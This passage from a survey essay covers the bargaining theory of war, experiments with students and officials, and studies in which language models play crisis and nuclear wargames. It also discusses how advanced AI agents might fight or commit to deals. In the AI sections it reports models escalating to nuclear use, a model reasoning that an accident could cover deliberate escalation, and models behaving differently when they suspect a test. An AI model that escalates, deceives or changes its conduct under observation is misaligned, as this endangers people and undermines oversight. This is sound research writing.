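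The standard equilibrium accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in behaviour across the games, roles and voting rules. A model that Kim and colleagues call team equilibrium accounted for 76 per cent. It assumes that team members have the same interests on average, but that each has private leanings that vary at random, and that each side allows for how the other will vote. In 21 of 24 cases, the model correctly predicted whether players would be more or less aggressive than in the standard equilibrium.

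The experimenters set the payoffs and the team model has only one number to estimate, so the random choices don't make this fit too easy. In 12 of the 24 cases, the model predicts the same result whatever that number is, and all 12 predictions were right.

Teams were more likely than individuals to make the choice that earned the most against their actual opponents. But their games were no closer to the standard equilibrium, because a sensible response to an opponent who departs from equilibrium is often to depart from it too. Treating a state as a unitary actor can therefore give the wrong answer even when everybody in its government wants much the same thing.

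This experiment includes bluffing, which Quek's leaves out. But the first side's strength was hidden in every game. Without comparison games in which both sides knew that strength, the results can't show how much of the fighting private information caused.

### From students to governments

Quek paid players 50 cents a point for nine of their 17 rounds, so the 2 points that war cost were worth at most a dollar. He argues that the size of the stakes shouldn't matter, because the model's predictions depend on how the payoffs compare with each other. He also suggests that people would be less trusting if a broken promise could cost lives, in which case commitment problems would have a larger effect outside the laboratory. That is plausible, but larger stakes could also make people more careful and less willing to fight out of irritation.

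Using students does not obviously distort the comparisons between conditions. Tingley notes that leaders may have more experience of shifting power, and in his experiment practice brought players' behavior closer to what the theory predicts. He sees no clear reason why leaders would respond less than students to a longer future. Leaders might still have biases that students lack, which psychologists study with other methods.

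The wording varied too. Quek told players they were national leaders who wanted the best deal for their country, while McBride and Skaperdas avoided mentioning war and asked players to choose "split" or "flip". Players responded to the payoffs under both kinds of wording, so warlike language probably isn't necessary for these results. But the games also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much the wording affected the amount of fighting.

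Enforcement in Quek's experiment was perfect because the computer did not let A change its demand. Real guarantors can lose interest or arrive late, as the African peacekeepers did in Chad. The experiment compared a perfect guarantee with none, so the gap between 63 and 17 per cent probably overstates how much peacekeepers or a treaty could achieve.

These experiments also cannot show whether commitment problems or information problems cause more wars. Quek created a commitment problem by letting A change its demand, and he could have created a stronger information problem by giving some players lower costs. How often governments face either problem, and how severely, depends on conditions outside the laboratory.

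## Psychological evidence against the rationality assumption

Because most players in the laboratory experiments were students, psychologists and political scientists have also studied officials, leaders and people living through conflicts. Their findings suggest that leaders may misjudge their chances of winning, value outcomes in ways the bargaining model doesn't allow, or misread what the other side does.

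### Overconfidence

In experimental wargames that Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported in 2006, players were overconfident about how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. This doesn't prove that overconfidence made them attack, because people who want to fight may talk themselves into expecting to win.

The best evidence on real officials comes from Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He asked 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chance that statements about world affairs were true. Of the statements they thought 90 per cent likely, only 57 per cent were true. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

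But too much certainty can make a government too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Of the statements that officials thought only 10 per cent likely to be true, 32 per cent were true. A government that made the same mistake about its chances of winning a war would underestimate them and concede more than it needed to.

Another of Friedman's results comes closer to mutual optimism. He asked some officials how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked others how likely the reverse was. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 per cent, when they should have added up to 100. If two states made the same error in estimating their chances of winning a war, their estimates would be too high by 0.10 in total. In the first territorial example, the two sides' costs of war total 0.25, so this error would still leave room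 for a deal. It could rule out a deal only if the costs of war were low or the two sides already disagreed for other reasons.

The survey also measured quick judgements, and careful staff work may produce better ones. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. A commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS (2023) argues that states systematically overestimate their power, a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

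Overconfidence may persist because it is sometimes an advantage. *Fortune Favours the Bold* describes a computer simulation of competing states in which overconfident states can do better than accurate ones.

### Experts who disagree about the same facts

Fearon assumed that rational leaders with the same information would agree about who was likely to win. In 2000 the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner objected that war is so complicated that experts with the same information will still disagree. If he is right, two governments could share all their information and both still expect to win.

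*War and Chance* (Friedman 2019) describes how President Barack Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. When Obama asked them in April 2011 how likely it was, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 per cent, and the agency's deputy director said about 60. Teams assigned to argue the sceptical case went as low as 30. Rational people who start from the same assumptions should move closer to agreement once they hear each other's estimates, but Obama's advisers didn't know how to resolve their differences. The example is imperfect because those teams had been told to be sceptical, and because the question was about one man's location, not the outcome of a war.

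Alastair Smith and Allan Stam built this kind of disagreement into a bargaining model in 2004. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, as if it had already seen its army win 8 battles out of 10, while B puts A's chance at 0.4, as if A had won only 4 out of 10. If continuing the war would cost them 0.25 in total, no deal is acceptable to both, because their estimates differ by 0.4. Each new battle gives them the same evidence, so their estimates move closer together whoever wins. After seven battles the gap is 4/17, or about 0.24, and they can settle.

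If continuing the war would cost 0.35, the two sides could settle after only two battles, but they would still disagree by 0.33. According to *Is It All About a Rational Duel* (Öztürk, 2020), Smith and Stam conclude that costly wars are shorter but leave a less stable peace, because the two sides have learned less from the fighting.

Models like this one can explain wars without assuming private information. But a theorist who can freely choose each side's starting beliefs can explain almost any war, so these models need separate evidence of what leaders believed before the war.

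### Gambling to avoid a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge risky outcomes as gains or losses compared with a reference point, such as what they already have. Losses matter more to them than gains of the same size. They tend to avoid risks when they expect to gain and to gamble when they expect to lose. Öztürk criticizes the bargaining model for leaving out this willingness to gamble.

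Suppose A and B in the first territorial example each regard the whole strip as rightfully theirs, so any compromise feels like a loss to both. Suppose also that the pain of a loss grows with its square root, so that losing the whole strip hurts only twice as much as losing a quarter of it. A will then insist on at least 0.629 of the territory, and B will concede no more than 0.637. The bargaining range was 0.50 to 0.75 in the original example, so it has almost disappeared.

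The square root exaggerates the effect. With the milder curve Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments in 1992, the range would still run from about 0.53 to 0.73. If A instead saw itself as starting with nothing, any share would feel like a gain, and A would accept less than 0.50 to avoid the gamble of war.

The reference point therefore determines whether prospect theory predicts more war or less, and researchers can seldom observe it. In a 1998 book, Rose McDermott used the theory to explain President Jimmy Carter's attempt in April 1980 to rescue the Americans held hostage in Tehran. If Carter was comparing his situation with the time before the hostages were taken, he was facing a loss and had reason to gamble. If he had got used to the crisis, a negotiated release would have felt like a gain, and he should have been cautious. Researchers can't infer his reference point from the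 fact that he gambled, because that is the decision the theory is supposed to explain. A simpler explanation is that he was an unpopular president facing an election and had little to lose.

### Goods that people refuse to sell

Defenders of the bargaining model often argue that no issue is truly indivisible, because one side can compensate the other for giving it up. Lake and Wan allow that this may fail when people are attached to territory for religious or nationalist reasons. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when people are offered compensation for giving up something they are attached to in this way, in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*.

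Ginges and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Everybody in the experiments opposed the proposed compromises, but some said that no benefit to their people could justify a concession. The researchers call this group moral absolutists, and it included 46 per cent of the settlers and more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

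Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the first version for settlers, for example, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank in return for peace. In the second, the United States would also pay Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years. In the third, instead of the payment, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

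The added benefit reduced anger and support for violence among people who were not absolutists, as the bargaining model would predict, but increased both among absolutists. By contrast, when the other side made a sacrifice, the odds that a settler would strongly support violence against the deal fell by about three quarters, and the odds that a Palestinian student would react with intense anger and disgust fell by about half. The sacrifice did not make people more confident that the deal would be carried out, so it probably didn't work by easing a commitment problem.

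The deals were hypothetical, and people may sound less willing to compromise in an interview than they would be if offered a real agreement. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* also notes that some researchers identify sacred values with a single question about whether a person would ever compromise. Some people may answer "never" as a bargaining position. Ginges and colleagues quote an interview in which the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said that if Israel apologized for 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating" over the right of return.

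A more recent survey suggests that many compromises are still possible. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in 2022 to rank possible agreements against the status quo. The agreements combined eight issues, including settlements, Jerusalem and access to holy sites, in 256 ways. The researchers estimated that both publics preferred 55 of these combinations to the status quo.

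This doesn't refute the earlier study, because the method assumes people will make trade-offs and measures average preferences, which can hide a determined minority. The eight issues didn't include the right of return, which most refugees in the earlier study had treated as sacred. The agreements also exchanged one political concession for another and offered no money.

*What Sustains Wars*, a later work from the same research programme as the 2007 study, warns that business-like negotiations over such conflicts would probably fail. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that negotiators can bargain over sacred goods but may have to offer something the other side recognizes as a comparable sacrifice. They also do not show that threats would backfire, because they tested added benefits, not added penalties.

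### How leaders read an adversary

Costly signals can work only if the other side notices and understands them. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines whether leaders and intelligence services notice and understand such signals when they judge an adversary's long-term intentions. It uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

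Leaders often relied on personal impressions to judge an adversary's intentions. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, met Hitler and came away satisfied that he would keep his word. Some of Chamberlain's colleagues thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain changed his mind only after Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939. The invasion was a costly action, but it also broke a promise Hitler had made to him in person. Private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev also helped change Ronald Reagan's view of the Soviet Union. Despite the Soviet Union's costly efforts to reassure the United States, Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still believed it was expansionist.

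Intelligence services relied mainly on counting weapons. In April 1938, the British military chiefs used the growth of the German army to estimate that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

It is harder to show that these people were irrational. Suppose a hostile state would withdraw from a foreign war one time in five, and a friendly state four times in five. An observer who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a state is hostile should lower that to 50 per cent if it withdraws. But if the observer believes that hostile states withdraw as often as friendly ones, to put their enemies off guard, the estimate should stay at 80 per cent. Weinberger's refusal to change his mind could reflect stubbornness or a different theory of how hostile states behave. Yarhi-Milo does not judge who was right about the adversary, and she accepts that relying on personal impressions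 is in some sense rational.

Her findings are still a problem for the idea that costly signals can prevent war. A government can't easily design a convincing signal if the other side's president is judging its leader's manner, the intelligence service is counting its tanks, and the defence secretary thinks any concession is a trick.

### Whether groups correct the errors

Leaders usually consult others before starting a war, so individual biases might cancel out. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) tested this in three large experiments. They examined three biases that favour conflict: the tendencies to gamble when facing a loss, to think less of an offer because an enemy made it, and to assume that harm was deliberate.

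Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did. Neither putting one member in charge nor giving everybody an equal say made a significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected, and that group deliberation was unlikely to prevent this.

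In the crisis game that Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel studied, teams chose the most profitable action more often than individuals did. Groups may therefore be better at working out how to respond to an opponent, but no less hostile and no less willing to gamble. Temporary groups in an experiment lack the time, staff and expert advice that a government has.

### Replies from defenders of rationality

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue in *How States Think* (2023) that most leaders act rationally most of the time. They call a decision rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from real deliberation. They judge that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine met this standard and that the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 did not.

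Friedman's survey counts against the related claim, common among realist scholars, that officials judge uncertainty well because they have strong reasons to. The officials were about as overconfident as members of the public who took the same survey. But the survey doesn't directly refute Mearsheimer and Rosato, because respondents answered quickly and with little deliberation.

Even if Mearsheimer and Rosato are right, their argument does little to support the bargaining model, which requires more of leaders than careful deliberation and a credible theory. Two governments could each meet that standard, rely on different theories and both expect to win. Mearsheimer and Rosato would call both governments rational, but Kirshner thought Fearon's theory couldn't explain this kind of disagreement.

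In 2017, Robert Powell took the more pragmatic view that behavioural work on international relations is a research bet, to be judged by whether adding a bias to the theory explains something that simpler models miss. Hardly anyone doubts that leaders depart from perfect rationality, so on this view showing that they do isn't enough. The research on sacred values meets this standard best, since the ordinary bargaining model would not predict that offering people more could make them angrier. The case for prospect theory is weaker until researchers can identify reference points in advance.

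The political scientist Jonathan Renshon wrote with Kahneman that common biases favour hawks. But he told Hodder (*Willing to War*, 2007) that he did not think cognitive biases were the main explanation for decisions to go to war.

### Biases within the bargaining model

Öztürk separates the sources of a disagreement about power, which may be psychological, from how it leads to war, which the bargaining model explains. Psychological theories and the bargaining model can therefore be used together. The first territorial example shows how different mistakes would change the bargaining range.

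| Mistake | Shares for A that both sides prefer to war |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, not 0.6 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| A thinks its chance is 0.8 and B thinks A's chance is 0.5 | none |
| B thinks A's chance is 0.7 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Both think war will cost twice as much as it would | 0.40 to 0.90 |

Some errors make peace easier, much as emotional arousal made players less prone to commitment problems. Others narrow the range of acceptable deals without eliminating it. In the second row of the table, the two sides think a deal would save them only 0.05 in total, so a much smaller power shift would be enough for a preventive war.

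A bias is an alternative to the standard explanations only if it would have caused the war even without private information or a commitment problem. The mistakes in the third row would meet this condition. In his behavioural reading of the Iraq war, Lake comes close to claiming that the biases involved met it.

### Minds and organizations

Overconfidence, gambling to avoid losses and trust in personal impressions come from human psychology. They appear in people deciding alone, and deciding in a group doesn't reliably remove them. Refusing to trade sacred goods is also psychological, although a person's community helps determine what is sacred.

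Other errors come from how an organization works and could occur even if everyone in it reasoned well. Intelligence services judge intentions by counting weapons partly because weapons are what they collect information about. Yarhi-Milo found that American estimates of future Soviet forces depended on assumptions about Soviet intentions, and that analysts then used those estimates to infer the intentions. If one office supplies the assumptions and another draws the conclusions, neither may notice that the reasoning is circular. The German army's single war plan in 1914 and the flattering reports that reached Putin before 2022 were also organizational failures, although wishful thinking may have made them worse.

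These errors need different remedies. Before the survey, Friedman showed randomly chosen officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average error score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who didn't see it. The explanation helped, but they would have done better still, with a score of 0.25, by answering "50 per cent" to every question. Renshon describes an experiment in which telling people about another bias, the habit of blaming others' actions on their character instead of their circumstances, made it stronger. Even training that worked perfectly would not help an intelligence service that collects the wrong information, or a ruler whose subordinates are afraid to tell him the truth.

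## Experiments in which language models play conflict games

Research on human officials may not apply to AI systems, which don't share human psychology. The only direct evidence so far of how AI systems behave in conflicts comes from games played by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher describes a conflict in writing and asks the model to choose a move, so the games measure how models respond to descriptions of conflict.

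An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), had five models play simulated nations. The models got into arms races, escalated in ways that were hard to predict and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and the most detailed evidence now comes from two studies published in 2026.

### Attack or do nothing

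In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play 320 games against copies of themselves. In each round, the players choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome for a player is to attack while the other does nothing. Peace is second best, a mutual attack is third, and being attacked while doing nothing is worst.

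Every game could last up to ten rounds, but in the standard version the players did not know how many rounds there would be. In the three other versions, Chupilkin added a third player, told the players there would be exactly ten rounds, or let them send non-binding messages. The table gives the share of games that ended in war.

| Model | Standard | Three players | Known end | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
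| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini (Google) | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The experiment most closely resembles Fearon's first-strike problem, in which both sides would be better off at peace but each gains by attacking first. It tests how models respond to fear of attack and to the prospect of further rounds. It doesn't test bargaining over something the players could divide, because they couldn't make offers.

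When the players know which round is the last, the results are close to what theory predicts. Attacking is better in the last round whatever the other player does, so both players should expect war then. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round, where theory predicts war will start. All 80 games ended in war, but only 60 of them in the first round. In a different game, Quek's students fought 63 per cent of the time when theory predicted certain war.

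However, the models may have been repeating a textbook answer. Gemini used the standard name for this reasoning when it wrote "I will use backward induction". *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that models given only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same ranking of outcomes, chose the textbook solution about 91 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to realistic stories, the models played more selfishly. Models may therefore act like the rational players of game theory mainly when a problem looks like a game theory exercise.

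Adding a third player makes war more likely even if nobody becomes more aggressive. GPT-5 Mini's two-player games ended in war 75 per cent of the time, as would happen if each player attacked half the time. With three such players, 87.5 per cent of games would end in war, so the extra player alone could explain most of the rise to 95 per cent. It can't explain Sonnet's rise from 0 to 30 per cent, because Sonnet never attacked in the standard games.

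Chupilkin argues that messages reduced war by letting players signal and build trust. But nearly all of the reduction came in the first round, when players attacked in 51 of the 80 standard games and 33 of the 80 games with messages. By his description, players saw each other's messages only from the second round on, so the first-round reduction must have come from telling players that they could communicate, or from some other change in the instructions.

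He also ranks the outcomes in his instructions without explaining whether payoffs add up over the rounds. Attacking is always better if only the final outcome counts, but waiting may be better if every peaceful round earns something. Sonnet wrote of "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", while GPT-5 concentrated on avoiding the worst result. Part of the difference between the two models may come from how they interpreted the rules.

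### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced what they meant to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Eight of the options were concessions or withdrawals, and no model chose any of them. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games.

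Payne's scoring helps to explain this. Whichever side takes the more aggressive action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. A player that makes a concession therefore loses territory unless its opponent concedes at least as much. Fighting wears down both armies, but these losses don't count towards the final result. In the bargaining model, both sides can gain from a deal because fighting destroys something they value. In Payne's game, one side's gain in territory is the other's loss, so there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting unless both fear all-out nuclear war.

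The players saw descriptions of the actions without their numerical values, so they can't simply have calculated the best move. But Payne's scenarios warned them about the consequences of weakness. In one, allies would defect if a leader backed down. In another, the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate". Refusing to concede was a reasonable response to these scenarios.

Only 27 per cent of 285 conditional threats led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn. This figure understates how well threats worked, because Payne counts a threat as a failure if the opponent's behaviour stayed the same. A warning against using nuclear weapons, for example, has succeeded if the opponent keeps fighting without them.

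Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one scenario, the side with more territory after 15 turns would win everything. Under that rule, a player that is behind on the last turn has little to lose by escalating, like the leaders in Goemans's theory who can't survive even a modest defeat.

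Payne suggests that OpenAI's safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that facing certain defeat overcame this reluctance, but he acknowledges that he can't prove this. The scenarios with deadlines also described different dangers, such as the overthrow of the government, so he can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and higher stakes.

Payne also added accidents, which replaced a player's nuclear-level action with a more aggressive one 5 to 15 per cent of the time. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and points out that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars.

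The accidents created private information, because only the affected player knew that an action was unintended. In one game, Claude reasoned that its opponent might mistake an accident for part of a plan, which could provide cover for deliberate escalation. This is the kind of incentive to misrepresent that Fearon described. But Payne ran no comparison games in which both players knew about accidents, so the results can't show how much the secrecy contributed to escalation.

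### Where the escalation comes from

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, the nuclear policy researchers Panda and Reddie (2026) think models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Writing about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war is much rarer.

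In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suspect that the escalation comes from the games themselves. They had language models play out a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The models could write any move they liked and set their own goals, and they avoided war. They avoided it again when one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

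League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differs from Payne's in several ways. They propose running one model a few hundred times, varying the goals and whether players choose from a menu. Both explanations could be partly right, since an instruction to win may lead a model to draw on the writing about strategy in its training data.

### Bargaining, private information and shifting power

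In the game where one country received new weapons, the balance of power had already shifted when play began, so neither country had a future shift to prevent. The peaceful result therefore doesn't count against the theory of preventive war.

Payne's games include a rising power and a declining one, and he finds preventive reasoning in all of them. But under the rules he describes, military forces change only through fighting, so neither state was due to grow stronger. Claude's output included the line "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The games show that models can produce preventive reasoning when the instructions describe an opportunity that may not return, but they don't test whether a real power shift would prevent a deal.

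In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play 3,604 games based on the American effort to acquire Greenland. All eight became more aggressive when the instructions raised the possibility of American coercion. Emphasizing Greenland's legal rights brought escalation back almost to its usual level. The United States acquired the island peacefully in only 1.9 per cent of games. This doesn't show that bargaining failed, because Denmark and Greenland may have preferred the status quo to any available deal, and the United States may not have wanted the island enough to fight for it.

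Some trading experiments include both offers and private information. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), players traded coloured chips without knowing what the chips were worth to each other. Two older models achieved 62 per cent of the possible gains and people achieved 59 per cent. Models and people both left large gains unrealized, as theory predicts when players don't know how much the others value the chips. But players couldn't seize chips by force, and a failed trade left both sides with what they already had.

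In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargain over a supply contract, and only the buyer knows how much demand there is. This comes closer to the bargaining model of war, because delay reduces what the two sides can share, much as fighting does. Unlike in war, though, neither side can impose terms on the other.

None of these experiments tests bargaining over a divisible prize, with the option of a costly fight, when either resolve is hidden or power is about to shift. Chupilkin names private information and shifting power as next steps. Quek's game would be easy to run with language models, both with and without enforcement.

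### Comparisons with people

Payne cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students in four crisis simulations, with less clear results.

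The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models therefore predicted the students' choices little or no better than chance.

Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the students' increase was smaller. Some escalation may therefore come from the way such simulations unfold, so a model that escalates in one is not necessarily more warlike than a person.

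*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. It finds none on the standard contest games, which resemble fighting in that rivals spend resources to win a prize and the loser doesn't get back what it spent.

### Wording, memory and tests

Small changes in a description can reverse a model's choice. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery in a crowded district, killing as many civilians there as it would save on its own side. The model attacked 10 times out of 12 when it played the United States against China, but never when the two countries' names were swapped. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

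Chupilkin did not test other wordings of his game. He argues that there is no natural set of possible prompts to sample from, and that rewording can change the game itself. Some rewordings do, but researchers can also reword a game without changing its payoffs. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) rewords the prisoner's dilemma in this way, and also varies how players receive the record of earlier rounds.

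Rewording a scenario could also help to show whether a model is reasoning or reciting, although models are good at recognizing reworded games. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), they often recognized a disguised version of noughts and crosses from its rules. Models can also repeat familiar history instead of reasoning from what has happened in the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of earlier events in the game.

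Models may also detect that they are being tested. A crisis between "State Alpha" and "State Beta" is obviously fictional, so a model might use nuclear weapons as freely as a person playing a board game. The evidence on how much this awareness matters is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, after which the model misbehaved more in some cases.

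Newer models have replaced those that Chupilkin and Payne tested. The models in each study behaved differently from one another, so it is risky to assume that their successors will behave as they did.

### Playing a leader

In most of these games, the researchers give the model its goals and sometimes a personality. Payne described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, and when Gemini played that leader, it wrote that its unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Payne points out that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how aggressive any of them would be without an assigned role.

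A model that plays a president doesn't lose any territory or soldiers of its own. An AI system pursuing its own goals might value the prize and the losses from fighting differently from the leader it plays in a game.

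## Arguments for and against applying the model to AI systems

The bargaining model assumes that each side is a single actor with consistent goals that draws the right conclusions from what it knows. Governments often don't fit this description, because they have rival factions, frightened subordinates and leaders with careers to protect. An advanced AI agent might have none of these if it is pursuing its own goals rather than playing a president in a game. The model could therefore describe conflict between such agents better than it describes human wars.

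### The causes that would remain

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, builds on Fearon's theory to ask when artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities or better, would fight. He calls a conflict costly if every agent involved would have preferred some other outcome. He treats rational agents as expected-utility maximizers, which choose whatever has the highest average value given their goals and beliefs. He thinks such agents can end up in a costly conflict for only six reasons.

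| Cause | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Private information that an agent can't or won't reveal | One side gambles that the other will give in |
| No way to commit to a settlement | One side attacks a rival that is growing stronger |
| An indivisible prize and no way to draw lots for it | Two sides fight over a holy site |
| A bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Each side expects the other not to cooperate, so neither does |
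| Miscoordination | Each side binds itself to a demand the other has ruled out |
| Fear of agents that punish cooperation | One side attacks because it expects punishment for holding back |

Clifton considers the last cause implausible and the bad equilibrium unlikely. His argument that the list is complete starts with agents that know everything about each other. According to a 2010 theorem by Adam Kalai and colleagues, if such agents can make conditional commitments and draw lots together, they have an equilibrium that wastes nothing and gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone. If every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must lack one of those abilities or some information about each other. If an equilibrium without waste exists and they fight anyway, they have either settled on a bad one or failed to coordinate on any.

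The argument is informal, and it applies only to expected-utility maximizers. Evidence also can't disprove a complete list, because any costly conflict between such agents will fit somewhere on it. Designers can use it to decide which problems to look for, but not to predict how often agents will face them.

Miscoordination is the main addition to Fearon, who assumed that the two sides would find a good equilibrium if there was one. Suppose two equally strong agents dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.3 by fighting, whoever won. Before talking, each binds itself to a minimum share of either 0.4 or 0.6. If both choose 0.4, they split the prize equally. If only one chooses 0.6, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. If both choose 0.6, they fight, and each gets 0.2 on average. An agent should choose 0.6 if it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that the other will. Two agents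 that both put the chance at one in four will therefore go to war, even though neither hid its strength or broke its word.

### Revealing secrets safely

Clifton's main reason for optimism is that AI agents may be much better than states at proving what they know and binding themselves to agreements. For instance, an agent might let a rival inspect a copy of it. If agents can prove their resolve, the most resolved will do so, because rivals will then back down. Any agent that stays silent will look less resolved, so the next most resolved will gain by revealing itself too, and so on down the scale, in a process economists call unravelling.

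Unravelling, in which each side reveals its strength because silence would suggest weakness, can fail when the information would help an enemy. In 1950, China couldn't reveal its strength in Korea without helping the United States prepare. Clifton proposes conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its strength only after its rival has bound itself to a deal and promised not to exploit what it learns. Copies of the two agents could also inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires.

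*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that better information doesn't solve commitment problems. The agents also need some way to bind themselves to an agreement. Clifton mentions a proposal for the agents to build a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

### Promises written in code

Agents that can read each other's code might be able to make conditional promises without an outside enforcer. Suppose two agents each choose whether to attack or hold back. Each gets 2 if both hold back and 0 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. Without such promises, each agent does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 0.

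Now suppose each side submits a program to make the choice, and each program reads the other before acting. Suppose both sides submit this program: "Hold back if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise attack." Both programs hold back, and each side gets 2. A side that submits anything else faces an attack and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to a 1984 paper.

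The same idea could avert a preventive war. In the earlier power-shift example, A attacks because B can't bind itself to keep sharing the prize once B is stronger. If A could read B's code and see that B would keep sharing, A would have no reason to attack. This works only if the code A reads will determine B's decisions and B can't replace it later.

Requiring identical code is fragile, because a difference in one variable name could lead to war. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a more flexible program, which attacks unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will hold back. When two such programs meet, both find a proof and hold back, provided the maximum length is large enough. Each program seems to be waiting for the other, and about 95 per cent of the roughly 100 computer science students and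 academics who heard the problem at talks guessed that both searches would fail. The result follows from a version of Löb's theorem in logic, which implies roughly that if finding a proof that the programs will hold back would make them hold back, then such a proof exists.

The theorem can also lead programs to attack. If two programs each hold back unless they can prove that the other will attack, they will attack each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when one of these programs meets the suspicious kind, the suspicious program attacks while the other holds back and loses 1. Designers with good intentions could easily choose the wrong program, because holding back by default sounds friendlier. Language models can already write programs for games like these, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025),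 in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found both deceptive and cooperative strategies among them.

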